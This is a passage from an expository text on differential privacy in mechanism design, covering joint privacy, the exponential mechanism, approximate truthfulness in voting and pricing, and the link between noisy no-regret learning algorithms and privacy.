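Many mechanisms give each participant a separate outcome. Pai and Roth describe a navigation service that collects everyone's starting point and destination and sends each driver a route. Under ordinary differential privacy, the full list of routes could depend only slightly on any one driver's destination. Because that list includes her own route, the service would be useless to her.

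Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, proposed joint differential privacy for such cases. Write M(D)₋ᵢ for the outcomes that everyone except person i receives. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every person i, every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in her report, and every set S of outcomes for the others,

Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ

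A participant's report may affect her own outcome by any amount the designer chooses, but it must have only a slight effect on the other participants' outcomes, even when those are taken together.

Joint privacy alone does not discourage lying. A mechanism that pays each person whatever sum she names satisfies the definition with ε = 0, since nobody's report affects what anyone else receives. Yet everyone would name a large sum. The designer must also make sure that each person gets the best outcome available to her by reporting honestly.

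A shop can do this by using the reports to choose one price privately, then selling to everyone who reported at least that price. A lie could help a buyer by changing the price, but her gain from that is at most tanh(ε/2). It could also change whether she buys, but honesty is already best at any given price. Roth proves the general result, in which the mechanism privately chooses a public result and then gives each person an outcome based on that result and her own report. If honesty is best for every fixed public result, the limit on the gain holds for the whole mechanism. Lying can also hurt a buyer here, because if she exaggerates she may have to pay more than the item is worth to her. When the only outcome is a public one, by contrast, every report is nearly as good as any other.

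*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* compares the public result to a notice on a billboard, which each person combines with her own data. Under the billboard lemma, which the paper uses, the outcomes are jointly private if the notice is differentially private. *Truthful Linear Regression* (2015) applies the lemma to payments. If each person's payment depends only on her own data and a private estimate of the regression, the payments cannot reveal much about her to anyone else.

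The navigation service is harder to design because the best route for one driver depends on where the others drive. Kearns and colleagues have the service recommend a correlated equilibrium, a set of routes such that no driver gains by disobeying if everyone else obeys. In an α-approximate version, a driver gains at most α by disobeying. They prove that if the service is also (ε, δ)-jointly private, no driver can gain more than ε + δ + α by staying out or ignoring her route, as long as the others take part and obey. This is because she gains at most α by disobeying, and staying out hardly changes the others' routes.

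Without differential privacy, one person's report can greatly affect the outcome, even in a very large game. Kearns and colleagues imagine a crowd choosing between the beach and the mountains, where everyone wants company. A mountain lover gets 10 if everybody goes to the mountains and 5 if everybody goes to the beach. Both outcomes are equilibria, and one person's presence in either place hardly matters to anyone else. Suppose a mechanism sends everyone to the place that fewer people say they prefer. If mountain lovers are barely in the majority, one of them can pretend to prefer the beach, which sends everyone to the mountains and doubles her payoff.

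The theorem gives a weaker guarantee than the one for public outcomes. Taking part is nearly a driver's best choice if the others take part too, but it may not be if they do something else. Kearns and colleagues also assume that the service can verify what people tell it, so a driver can refuse to use it but cannot lie about her destination. Even when each of the n drivers has an effect of only about 1/n on any other, the amount a driver can gain shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as many drivers.

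Joint privacy also works badly when goods are scarce. If there is only one copy of a good, giving it to Alice means refusing it to Bob, so her report can greatly affect what he gets. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (2013) proves that no jointly private algorithm can come close to the best allocation in general if the number of copies of each good stays fixed as the number of people grows.

### The exponential mechanism

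McSherry and Talwar also gave a general way to choose an outcome privately. Give each outcome o a score q(D, o) that measures how good it is for the data D, and let Δ be the most that one report can change any outcome's score. The exponential mechanism picks each outcome with probability proportional to

e^(ε × q(D, o) / (2Δ))

Changing one report changes each of these weights, and therefore their total, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). An outcome's probability is its weight divided by the total, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The formula includes a 2 because both the weight and the total can change.

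In the vote on the chatbot's behaviour, the natural score for each behaviour is its number of votes. One report changes any count by at most 1, so Δ = 1 and each behaviour has weight e^(ε × votes / 2), which is e^(0.05 × votes) at ε = 0.1. The odds between two behaviours depend only on the difference between their vote counts.

| Leader's margin over the runner-up | Odds in the leader's favour | Chance that the leader wins if the third is far behind |
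|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 60 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 100 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 200 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

With a lead of 60 votes, the leader loses about 5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than when the company adds Laplace noise to the counts at the same ε. A lead of 100 votes is practically safe. With a lead of 20 votes, or two percentage points among 1,000 raters, the runner-up has more than a one in four chance of winning. Reducing ε to 0.02 would cut every limit on the gain to a fifth, but a leader ahead by 100 votes would then have odds of only 2.7 to 1 of winning.

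The general accuracy guarantee has a short proof. An outcome whose score is at least c below the best has at most e^(−εc/(2Δ)) times the best outcome's weight. If there are m possible outcomes, the probability of picking any that far behind is therefore at most m × e^(−εc/(2Δ)). Setting this equal to a small probability p and solving for c shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, the chosen outcome's score falls short of the best by no more than

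(2Δ/ε) × ln(m/p)

For the three behaviours at ε = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the shortfall is 20 × ln(300), or about 114 votes. If the company had 300 behaviours to choose from, the shortfall would rise only to 206, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of behaviours.

Without Rosa's vote, balanced and opinionated have 430 votes each and silent has 139. If she honestly votes for silent, it still has only about a one in four million chance of winning, and the other two are equally likely to win. Her expected utility is 0.3, as it was under plain counting. If she votes for balanced instead, the odds of balanced winning over opinionated rise from 1 to e^0.05, and the probability that balanced wins rises from 0.5 to 0.5125. She values balanced 0.6 more than opinionated, so lying gains her 0.6 × 0.0125 = 0.0075. Under plain counting, lying gained her 0.3, or 40 times as much.

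Her gain is well below the general limit of 0.05, partly because the exponential mechanism never reaches that limit. One report can raise the weights of some outcomes by a factor of e^(ε/2) and lower the rest by the same factor, which changes the odds between the two groups by a factor of at most e^ε, rather than the e^(2ε) that the definition of privacy alone would allow. The largest possible change in a probability is therefore tanh(ε/4), or 0.025 at ε = 0.1.

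If nine other supporters of silent join her, balanced leads by 440 to 430, its probability rises to 0.62, and each member who shares her utilities gains 0.07. If fifty supporters of silent switch, the lead is 50 votes and each gains 0.25, nearly as much as Rosa could have gained alone in a plain count.

McSherry and Talwar's main application was a digital-goods auction, in which a seller has unlimited copies of a product such as software. Each of n bidders reports a value between 0 and 1. The exponential mechanism picks a price, using the revenue at each price as its score, and the seller charges that price to everyone who reported at least as much. With high probability, the revenue falls short of the best fixed price's revenue by an amount of order (log n)/ε. Roth, in 2014, compares this with a shortfall of order √n for the best exactly truthful auction then known. The comparison favours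 the private auction only when the market is large enough for the chosen ε. Leaving out constants, the two shortfalls at ε = 0.1 are 92 and 100 for 10,000 bidders, and 138 and 1,000 for a million.

A seller who can charge more complicated prices does not have to settle for approximate truthfulness. Kearns and colleagues cite Huang and Kannan's proof that suitable payments make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful. This is little help to a company that cannot charge its raters based on their answers.

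### What a voting rule can achieve

Without payments, exact truthfulness is very hard to obtain. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It says that if at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order, a deterministic voting rule is truthful only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets her first choice. So every reasonable way of counting votes, not only the plain count, can put some voter in Rosa's position.

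Deterministic rules still fail even if we allow small gains from lying. A lie that changes the outcome changes it with certainty, so a voter who values the new outcome at 1 and the old one at 0 gains the full 1. Randomness helps a little. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a random rule is truthful only if it is a lottery over unilateral rules, which depend on one voter's ballot, and duple rules, which can produce only two outcomes. The company could follow a random rater, for example, or draw two of the three behaviours at random and hold a majority vote between them. Both procedures are truthful, but they often pick an unpopular behaviour. If a behaviour has 43 per cent of first choices, following a random rater selects it only 43 per cent of the time.

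In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Ariel Procaccia asked how closely such lotteries can approximate familiar voting rules. For plurality voting with four candidates, his best lottery elects someone who has, on average, two thirds as many votes as the true winner. In *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, Birrell and Pass (2011) also used randomness but allowed voters a small gain from lying. They argue that people will not lie for a tiny benefit if they dislike lying or if working out how to lie takes effort.

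They proved that any deterministic voting rule has a random version in which nobody can gain more than a chosen amount a. Their construction first asks how many ballots would have to change for each outcome to win under the original rule. Call this the outcome's distance, which is 0 for the actual winner. With k possible outcomes, the random version picks each with probability proportional to

max(1 − c × distance, 0), where c = a/(k(k + 1 + a))

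One ballot changes any distance by at most 1, so it changes each weight by at most c. This keeps the total variation distance small, which limits the gain from lying. Because the weights fall linearly with distance, an outcome more than 1/c ballots from winning has zero probability, whereas the exponential mechanism gives every outcome some chance. The linear version therefore doesn't satisfy pure differential privacy for any ε, since one ballot can turn an impossible outcome into a possible one, but it satisfies the weaker (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0 and a small δ.

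Birrell and Pass give the example of an election with 100 million voters, three candidates and a permitted gain of 0.001. The random version never elects anyone who is more than about 12,000 ballots from winning, which they round up to 12,500. They compare this with the number of ballots that officials might miscount or lose in a national election. They also say that a candidate who wins by 12,500 votes is certain to be elected, but certainty requires a lead of about 25,000, because moving one ballot from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two votes.

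The same formula requires a much larger lead, relative to group size, when the group is small. For the company's 1,000 raters and a permitted gain of 0.1, the cut-off is 123 ballots, so a behaviour needs a lead of about 246 votes to be sure of winning. The formula is conservative because it has to work for every voting rule, and a version designed for the plain count could use a steeper slope.

Birrell and Pass also claim that with n voters and k outcomes, a rule that keeps every gain below 1/(nk³) must be one of Gibbard's lotteries. For the company this threshold is about 0.00004. The claim is too strong. If the company follows a random rater but counts the votes instead with a probability of one in a million, nobody can gain more than one in a million by lying, yet the rule isn't one of Gibbard's lotteries. The proof considers only voters whose utilities fall in equal steps from their first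 choice to their last, while Gibbard's theorem requires truthfulness for every utility function. The rule in this counterexample approximates the plain count hardly better than following a random rater does, so their practical conclusion, that a rule with gains this small can't approximate the count well, may still hold.

Another lower bound by Birrell and Pass explains why they measure errors in ballots instead of requiring a rule to pick the correct winner with high probability in every election, including close ones. They prove that, with three outcomes and a permitted gain of 0.05, no rule can do this with a probability of at least 70 per cent unless the original rule is dictatorial.

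Differential privacy makes the limit stricter. Suppose "balanced" wins the plain count by so little that changing one ballot would make "opinionated" win. If a random rule picks the correct winner with probability at least p both before and after the change, then changing that ballot shifts the probability that "balanced" wins by at least 2p − 1. Under ε-privacy this shift is at most tanh(ε/2), so p is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.1, no ε-private rule can guarantee a probability above 52.5 per cent of picking the correct winner when a single ballot decides the vote.

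## Why a small gain from lying does not ensure honesty

The limit of tanh(ε/2) on the gain from lying applies to any pair of reports, so it also limits what a person can lose by lying. At ε = 0.1, an honest report is within 0.05 of her best report, but so is every other report she could make. Honesty may therefore have no advantage over lying, an objection that Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz raised to McSherry and Talwar's approach in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010). In some private mechanisms, a lie is always the better choice.

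### Mixing in a random choice

A company can make any rule private by ignoring the reports most of the time. Suppose it counts the votes for the three chatbot behaviours only one time in 30, and otherwise picks a behaviour uniformly at random. Whatever the raters say, each behaviour wins with probability between 0.322 and 0.356. The ratio of these numbers is 1.103, so the rule is private at ε = 0.1.

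Rosa's gain from abandoning silent for balanced falls from 0.3 to 0.01. Her expected utility, however, is now

(29/30) × (average of her three utilities) + (1/30) × (her expected utility under the plain count)

and her report affects only the second term. Whichever report was best for her under the plain count is therefore still best. The random choice has divided the gain from lying by 30, but it has also divided by 30 whatever other raters gain from being honest. Accuracy has collapsed too, since the winner of the vote becomes the default only about 36 per cent of the time.

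The exponential mechanism is far more accurate at the same ε, but it can also reward lying. Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, gives an example with a street that runs from 0 to 1. One resident lives at 0 and another at 2/3, and each wants a new facility as close to home as possible. The mechanism favours sites with a low total distance to the two homes. If both residents are honest, all sites between their homes have the same total and sites beyond 2/3 have a higher one, so the mechanism is less likely to choose a site beyond 2/3. If the second resident claims to live at 1, every site has a total of 1 and all are equally likely. This helps her because the sites just beyond her home become more likely. At ε = 0.1 the lie brings the facility closer by only about 0.0003 on average, but Xiao proves that it helps at every ε. The incentive to lie comes from the mechanism's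 noise, since always building at the median resident's home would give no one a reason to lie.

### Many small lies

Small gains from lying matter if enough people pursue them. Nissim and colleagues show this with a seller of digital goods. To put numbers on their example, suppose a thousand people each value a piece of software at either $70 or $120. The seller asks for their values, then uses the exponential mechanism with ε = 0.1 to choose between a price of $50 and a price of $100, scoring each by the revenue it would bring if the reports were true. Everyone can buy at the chosen price, whatever they reported.

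Suppose every buyer values the software at $120. Reporting $70 always makes the lower price more likely, so every buyer does best to report $70, whatever the others report.

| Buyers who lie | Chance of the $50 price | Seller's expected revenue | Gain to the next buyer who lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 72 billion | $100,000 | almost nothing |
| 400 | 0.7% | $99,700 | 1.7 cents |
| 450 | 7.6% | $96,200 | 18 cents |
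| 500 | 50% | $75,000 | 62 cents |
| 550 | 92% | $53,800 | 17 cents |
| 600 | 99.3% | $50,300 | 1.6 cents |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | $50,000 | (nobody left) |

No buyer gains more than 62 cents by lying, yet the seller loses half his revenue if everyone lies. Each lie helps each of the other 999 buyers as much as it helps the liar, so a lie that gains her 62 cents costs the seller about $625. The guarantee limits only the liar's own gain. Each buyer does best by lying, so the buyers don't need to coordinate.

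Similar damage can occur when a company publishes the average of 1,000 ratings with Laplace noise. Suppose 600 raters think the right figure is 0.6, the other 400 think it is 0.2, and each wants the published figure to be close to her own. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.44. If the first group reports 1 and the second reports 0, the average is 0.6, and nobody can do better by changing her report alone. Each rater's lie moves the average by at most 0.0004, but together the lies move it by 0.16, more than ten times the standard deviation of the noise at ε = 0.1.

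### The costs of lying

One reply is that people have reasons to be honest that don't come from the mechanism. According to Xiao, McSherry and Talwar hold that someone with so little to gain might as well tell the truth. This becomes a proper argument if the act of lying itself lowers a person's utility, as Birrell and Pass assume. If it lowers her utility by c, she will be honest whenever tanh(ε/2) is less than c. A buyer who would give up a dollar to avoid lying will be honest in the software example, where no lie gains her more than 62 cents.

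Not every buyer has to dislike lying. According to the table, 400 unscrupulous buyers reduce the seller's expected revenue by only about $300, but 600 reduce it by nearly half. The seller therefore needs to know roughly how many people dislike lying and how strongly, and he can't get either number from the theory. If he can rely on people to forgo a gain of only up to 0.01 rather than lie, he needs an ε of about 0.02. With that ε, a behaviour that leads by 100 votes among the company's 1,000 raters would often lose.

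The effort of finding a good lie could also deter people. Adding noise shrinks the reward for a lie without making the lie any easier to find, so at some point the search stops being worthwhile. This argument is strongest when the right lie depends on what others report. Rosa, for example, can safely abandon silent only if she knows it is far behind. The software buyers need no such knowledge, because understating their value always helps. One person can also work out a lie and tell everyone else, so the others don't have to search for it themselves.

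### A mechanism that punishes lies

Nissim and colleagues prefer to make honesty strictly better. They consider problems in which each person takes some action after seeing the outcome, such as buying at the chosen price or going to the nearest new school. The designer can sometimes restrict these actions. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. Everyone submits a report.
2. With probability 1 − q, the designer runs the exponential mechanism and lets everyone act freely.
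3. With probability q, the designer picks an outcome at random, ignoring the reports, and makes each person take whatever action would be best for her if her report were true.

In the third step, a report cannot change the outcome, so a lie can only force the liar into a worse action. Because the exponential mechanism has already made the gain from lying small, a small q is enough for this loss to outweigh it.

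Suppose the software seller sets q at 6 per cent. In that 6 per cent of runs, he chooses between the two prices by coin toss and bars anyone who reported $70 from buying at $100. A buyer who values the software at $120 but lied then loses $20 half the time. Over all runs, her expected penalty is 0.06 × $10, or 60 cents, while her expected gain is at most 0.94 × 62 cents, or about 59 cents, so honesty is strictly best for her whatever the others report. The seller's expected revenue is $98,500, compared with $50,000 if everyone lies.

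In this example, he could also make reports binding in every run, as Pai and Roth suggest for digital-goods auctions, so that a lie could always make the buyer miss a purchase she wanted. The random outcome in the third step matters when ordinary runs would rarely expose the lie.

For the general proof, let p be the lowest probability with which the random outcome exposes any particular lie, and let g be the least that an exposed lie costs. (Nissim and colleagues call g the gap.) The mechanism is exactly truthful if

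q × p × g ≥ 2ε

This condition is conservative. In the software example, counting $100 as 1, p is 0.5 and g is 0.2. With these values, no q could satisfy the condition at ε = 0.1, so a seller who relied on the theorem would have to choose a smaller ε.

The designer's loss has two parts. The punishing runs account for a loss of at most q, which has to be about 2ε/(pg), and the exponential mechanism's own shortfall is of order (ln n)/(nε) for n people. Reducing ε lowers the first loss and raises the second. The best compromise sets ε at about 1/√n, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and leaves a total loss of order √((ln n)/n), so halving the loss takes about four times as many people. The guarantee therefore means little unless the population is large. With the software example's p and g, the theorem's limit on the loss is above 1 for 1,000 buyers, which is too high to rule anything out. For a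 million buyers it is 0.064, or about $6.40 per buyer.

The method also requires several conditions:

- One report must have little effect on how good any given outcome is for the designer. Revenue from a single painting fails this test, because one high bid can raise the best possible revenue from nothing to a large sum.
- For any two things a person might report, some outcome must call for different actions, and the designer must be able to enforce them.
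- The number of possible outcomes must not grow too fast with the population, although a well-chosen random draw can relax this.
- A person's utility must not depend on the others' private information. If it does, honesty is best only when the others are honest too.

When people can report any point on a continuous line, very small lies are hard to punish. In this setting, Nissim and colleagues prove only that telling the truth is better for a person than making any report beyond a certain distance from it. A later section applies a similar guarantee, report-approximate truthfulness, to experts.

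Punishing lies is not enough to ensure honesty if the mechanism is not also private. Nissim and colleagues imagine a seller who charges either a tiny price or a high one, and charges the high price if even one buyer admits to a high value. Suppose the prices are 10 cents and $100, and 1,000 buyers each value the item at $120. If all the others claim a value of 10 cents, a buyer who tells the truth pays $100 instead of 10 cents. A small risk of being kept from buying if she lies will not persuade her to tell the truth, so everyone lies and the seller earns $100 in total instead of $100,000.

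A company that chooses one chatbot behaviour for everybody has no equivalent of a purchase it can forbid. It could instead follow a randomly chosen rater with probability q, which also punishes lies, but Nissim and colleagues note that this penalty shrinks as the number of people grows. If Rosa falsely names balanced, she loses 0.4 when the company picks her, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening each time it follows a random rater, so her expected penalty is 0.0004q. Under the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1, she gains 0.0075 from the same lie when balanced and opinionated are tied. To deter her, the company would have to follow a random rater about 95 per cent of the time.

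### Payments that restore exact truthfulness

If the designer can charge people, he can keep the exponential mechanism and make it exactly truthful. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, assume that each person reports a value between 0 and 1 for every outcome and that the designer wants the highest total value. Their proof starts from a fact in statistical physics. Among all lotteries over the outcomes, the exponential mechanism chooses the one that maximises

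expected total value + (2/ε) × entropy

where entropy measures how evenly a lottery spreads its probability. Each person pays the amount by which her report reduces this quantity for everyone else. Her value minus her payment then equals the quantity for the whole group, including her true value, minus a term that she cannot affect. She wants the designer to maximise the group's quantity, and he does so if she reports honestly. As ε grows, the entropy term vanishes and the payments become those of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a classic method that charges each person for the loss she causes to others.

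Suppose that without Rosa, balanced and opinionated have equal total values and silent has a much lower one. If she honestly reports 0.6 for balanced and 0 for opinionated, balanced wins with probability 0.5075 at ε = 0.1, and she pays 0.00225. If she exaggerates by reporting 1 for balanced, the probability rises to 0.5125. The increase is worth 0.003 to her, but her payment rises by 0.004.

Huang and Kannan assume that people are risk neutral about money and that the designer wants the highest total value, so their result does not cover a seller who wants the most revenue. They have no efficient way to compute the outcome and payments in general, though they find one for some auctions. The payments can also reveal information about the reports, so the designer may have to add noise to the payments too.

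### Careless reports and large stakes

By limiting each rater's influence, the company discourages careful thought as well as lying. Nissim and colleagues mention that the same lack of influence explains free-riding in large groups, where people leave others to pay for a public good. A careless report is a misreport, so answering carefully instead can improve a rater's expected outcome by at most tanh(ε/2). Suppose getting the default she prefers is worth $10 to her. Thinking the question through is then worth at most 50 cents to her at ε = 0.1, and at most 5 cents at ε = 0.01.

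Careless raters dilute the careful votes, even if they do not push the result in any particular direction. If 900 of the 1,000 raters click at random, a lead of 200 votes shrinks to about 20 on average. At ε = 0.1, the leading option's chance of winning then falls from near certainty to about 73 per cent. Reluctance to lie does not prevent this, because someone who clicks without thinking may not feel that she has lied.

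Large stakes are a separate problem because a person's dislike of lying may not grow with what she has to gain. Suppose $100 would make a rater lie for a firm that would earn an extra million dollars from its preferred default. Under the exponential mechanism's limit of tanh(ε/4), the company needs an ε of about 0.0004 to keep the firm's expected gain from the lie below $100. At that level, even a behaviour that all 1,000 raters named would win only 38 per cent of the time. The company would do better to tolerate a few such liars or screen them out than to choose an ε that deters them.

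### People who value privacy itself

Differential privacy can even encourage lying. It leaves a person with almost nothing to lose by misreporting, so she may do it to keep her true answer secret. Xiao shows that this can happen even in a mechanism that would be exactly truthful if people did not care about privacy.

He again considers a street on which each resident wants a facility, such as a hospital, close to home. To make the median rule private, he has the city add a random number of fictional residents at each possible location and build at the median of everyone, real and fictional. Whatever fictional residents are added, each real resident still does best by reporting honestly, so the rule is exactly truthful. It also satisfies the weaker definition of privacy, with a small δ.

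Suppose the city also publishes the noisy number of residents at every location, for other agencies to use. This release keeps the same privacy guarantee, and people who care only about the hospital still have no reason to lie. But the published counts reveal something about each resident's address. Xiao assumes that this disclosure harms the resident, who can avoid the harm by reporting the same location wherever she lives. In some cases, the effect of always reporting 0 on the hospital's site shrinks exponentially as the population grows, while the harm from disclosure stays above a fixed amount. With enough residents, she prefers to lie.

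Chen, Chong and colleagues (2011), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, solved this problem for elections between two candidates. The organiser counts the votes, adds random noise to the margin and announces only the winner. Chen and colleagues assume that an outcome does little harm to a voter's privacy if it would have been about as likely whatever she reported. Let F be the most privacy harm that any outcome can do her under an ε-private rule. They prove that she should vote honestly if her candidate's victory is worth at least 2F more to her than the other's.

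The proof holds the noise fixed and compares her two possible votes. If both lead to the same winner, her privacy cost is the same, and she has no reason to lie. If they lead to different winners, her honest vote elects her own candidate. This gains her at least 2F, while the privacy costs of the two outcomes differ by at most 2F. For example, if her candidate's victory is worth 1 to her and F is 5ε, she will vote honestly when ε is 0.1 or less.

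The comparison works even in a lopsided election, where one vote almost never matters. The voter's average gain from honesty and the privacy she would save by lying are then both very small, because both effects arise only when her vote changes the winner. The loss of accuracy is also small. The expected number of voters who get their preferred candidate is within 1/ε of the maximum, however many people vote. At ε = 0.1, that is a difference of at most ten voters.

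The result depends on voters having a clear preference. Someone who doesn't care who wins gains nothing from honesty, so even a slight concern for privacy could lead her to lie. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) allows the organiser to reward honest answers more directly. In one example, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the organiser polls people on which of two magazines is more popular and sends each participant a copy of the one she names. Such rewards can get most people in a large population to answer honestly, but not the few who value their privacy more than anything the organiser can offer.

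## Why no-regret algorithms that add noise are differentially private

In the mechanisms described so far, the designer adds noise to limit each person's influence, which reduces accuracy. A learner that follows experts instead needs noise to keep regret low, because without it regret can reach half the number of rounds. The amount of noise that keeps regret low also makes each choice of expert differentially private.

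### Following the leader without noise

Each expert's score in a round is 1 minus her loss, so scores lie between 0 and 1. The learner's regret is the best expert's total score minus the learner's total score. The simplest algorithm, Follow the Leader, picks the expert with the highest total score so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that it can perform badly when two experts take turns doing well.

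Suppose Ann scores 0 and Ben scores 0.5 in the first round. From the second round on, they alternate between 1 and 0, with Ann scoring 1 first. Whoever has the higher total after one round then scores 0 in the next. If the learner starts with Ann and then always picks the leader, it earns nothing in 10,000 rounds, while Ann and Ben each earn about 5,000.

Hartline proves that every deterministic algorithm has the same weakness. An adversary who knows the algorithm can predict which expert it will pick next, then give that expert a payoff of 0 and every other expert 1. The algorithm earns nothing, while at least one expert goes unpicked in at least half of the T rounds and so earns at least T/2.

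Follow the Leader is not private either, since it is deterministic and responds to the scores. Hartline notes that it is optimal when each round's scores are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so a learner can have low regret in that setting without being private. Low regret and privacy are linked only when the learner must do well on every possible sequence of scores.

### Two ways to randomise

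Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems*, revived a method that James Hannan had published in 1957. In their algorithm, Follow the Perturbed Leader, the learner does the following in each round:

1. It adds up each expert's past scores.
2. It draws a random number for each expert, from a distribution that does not depend on the scores, and adds it to her total.
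3. It picks the expert with the highest noisy total.
4. It observes everyone's score for the round.

If the noise is much larger than half a point, the learner in the example above picks Ann and Ben about equally often and earns about as much as either of them. Frongillo and colleagues point out that with Laplace noise, the learner's procedure is the same as Report Noisy Max, a basic tool of differential privacy. The company in the earlier example used Report Noisy Max to choose among three chatbot behaviours.

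Multiplicative Weights leaves the totals alone and randomises the choice instead. If Gᵢ is expert i's total score, the algorithm gives her the weight

wᵢ = e^(η × Gᵢ)

and picks her with probability wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. With totals of 60, 55 and 50 and a learning rate η of 0.1, the three probabilities are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186.

This is the exponential mechanism with total scores as the quality measure. The two sets of weights are the same when one report can change a total by at most 1 and η is ε/2. *Differentially Private Online Item Pricing* (2023) weights prices this way, using past revenue in place of an expert's score, to build a private selling mechanism with low regret.

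### Multiplicative Weights as a perturbed leader

Multiplicative Weights is also a special case of Follow the Perturbed Leader. The noise has to come from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/η, for which the probability that the noise Z is at most z is

Pr[Z ≤ z] = exp(−e^(−ηz))

The reason is that the expert with the highest Gᵢ + Zᵢ has the lowest e^(−η(Gᵢ + Zᵢ)), which equals e^(−ηZᵢ)/wᵢ. With Gumbel noise, the numerator exceeds any positive number x with probability e^(−x), so it has the same distribution as the waiting time, in minutes, for an event that happens at random once per minute on average. Dividing by wᵢ gives the waiting time for an event that happens wᵢ times per minute on average.

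The learner can equivalently give each expert i an alarm clock that rings at random at rate wᵢ, and pick the expert whose clock rings first. In any short interval, each clock's chance of ringing is proportional to its rate, so expert i's clock rings first with probability wᵢ divided by the sum of the weights, as in Multiplicative Weights.

Noise from an exponential distribution, which is never negative, works at least as well. *Improved Regret in Stochastic Decision-Theoretic Online Learning under Differential Privacy* (2025) relies on a proof by McKenna and Sheldon that adding this noise consistently outperforms the exponential mechanism. OpenDP, an open-source privacy library, uses exponential noise when the user asks for pure differential privacy, according to its guide *noisy max mechanisms*.

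### The privacy of a single selection

An expert who changes her report in one past round changes only her own score for that round, by at most 1. Under Multiplicative Weights, raising her total by 1 multiplies her weight by e^η and leaves the other weights unchanged, so her probability rises by a factor of at most e^η. The sum of the weights grows by at most the same factor, so no other expert's probability falls by more than that. Lowering her total has the opposite effects, within the same limits. A single selection is therefore η-private. In the example with three experts, an extra point for the second raises her probability from 0.307 to 0.329, a factor of 1.07, which is below the limit of e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

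For Laplace noise of scale b, pick any expert and hold everyone else's noise fixed. She wins if her own noise exceeds some threshold m. Changing one score, whether hers or a rival's, moves m by at most 1. The Laplace density at any point is at most e^(1/b) times the density one unit away, so

Pr[Z > m − 1] ≤ e^(1/b) × Pr[Z > m]

and her chance of winning changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b). This holds whatever the others' noise is, and so it also holds on average. Adding up the experts in any set extends it to that set, and the selection is 1/b-private.

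Changing a whole round can move Ann's threshold further because it can change every expert's score. If the event turns out differently, for example, Ann's total could rise by 1 while Ben's falls by 1, which moves her threshold by 2. The privacy level then doubles to 2/b for Laplace noise and 2η for Multiplicative Weights.

These levels do not depend on the number of experts, because the learner reveals only the winner. If it published all N noisy totals, changing a whole round could move each total by 1, and the level would be N/b. With ten experts, that is five times the level for revealing only the winner.

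For the Gumbel version, *Improved Regret in Stochastic Decision-Theoretic Online Learning under Differential Privacy* uses a noise scale of 2/ε, whereas *One-shot DP Top-k mechanisms*, a post on a privacy researchers' website, uses 1/ε. The larger scale is necessary if one change can raise some totals and lower others, but the smaller one is enough if all totals move in the same direction, as they do when a round is added to the record.

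### How stability keeps regret low

The argument in the other direction starts with an imaginary learner that sees each round's scores before choosing. It adds them to the totals and picks the expert with the highest total. Researchers call this strategy Be the Leader, and it always earns at least as much as the best expert.

Hartline's proof bounds how much the highest total rises in each round. Before the round, the new leader's total was no higher than the old leader's. The highest total therefore rises by no more than the new leader's score for that round, and Be the Leader earns that score. Over all rounds, it earns at least the final highest total. With Ann and Ben, it earns nearly 10,000, about twice what either of them does.

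Now add noise, and treat it as the scores from an extra round before the first. By the same argument, the imaginary learner's total, including this extra round, is at least as high as any expert's total plus her noise. In the extra round it earned the highest of the N noise values. So in the real rounds it falls short of the best expert by at most the highest noise value minus that expert's own. On average, this shortfall is at most

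E[max Z] − E[Z]

which is the cost of the noise. For Gumbel noise of scale 1/η, it is exactly ln(N)/η. Exponential noise with the same scale costs less: with ten experts, 1.93/η instead of 2.30/η.

The proof uses one draw of noise for all rounds, while the algorithm above draws new noise each round. If the scores are fixed in advance, both versions have the same expected regret, because the expected score in a round depends only on the distribution of that round's noise. Agarwal and Singh (2017), in *The Price of Differential Privacy for Online Learning*, use this fact to sharpen their regret bounds. Fresh draws are safer in practice, since an adversary who watched the learner's choices could gradually infer a single draw and exploit it.

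The real learner differs from the imaginary one only because its data lack the current round. Adding that round raises every total by between 0 and 1, which moves each expert's threshold by at most 1 and changes her probability by a factor of at most e^η. The real learner's expected score is then at least e^(−η) times the imaginary learner's, so it loses at most η per round. Together, the two costs give

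Regret ≤ ln(N)/η + ηT

The first term is the regret that the noise adds, and the second is the change that one more round makes. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, split regret in the same way and describe the same tradeoff, in which more randomness makes the learner more stable but its predictions worse.

Hartline presents a version of Kalai and Vempala's proof that uses coin tosses to show where the stability comes from. Each expert has a coin that lands heads with a small probability p, and gets a bonus point for every tails before her first heads. To find the winner, we repeatedly toss the coin of the remaining expert with the lowest total. She gains a point if it lands tails and drops out if it lands heads. Once only one expert remains, with probability 1 − p her next toss is tails and puts her at least a point ahead of everyone else. One more round of scores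 cannot then put anybody in front of her, so the round changes the winner with probability at most p.

### One noise level for both aims

The limit on regret is lowest when its two terms are equal, which happens at

η = √(ln(N)/T)

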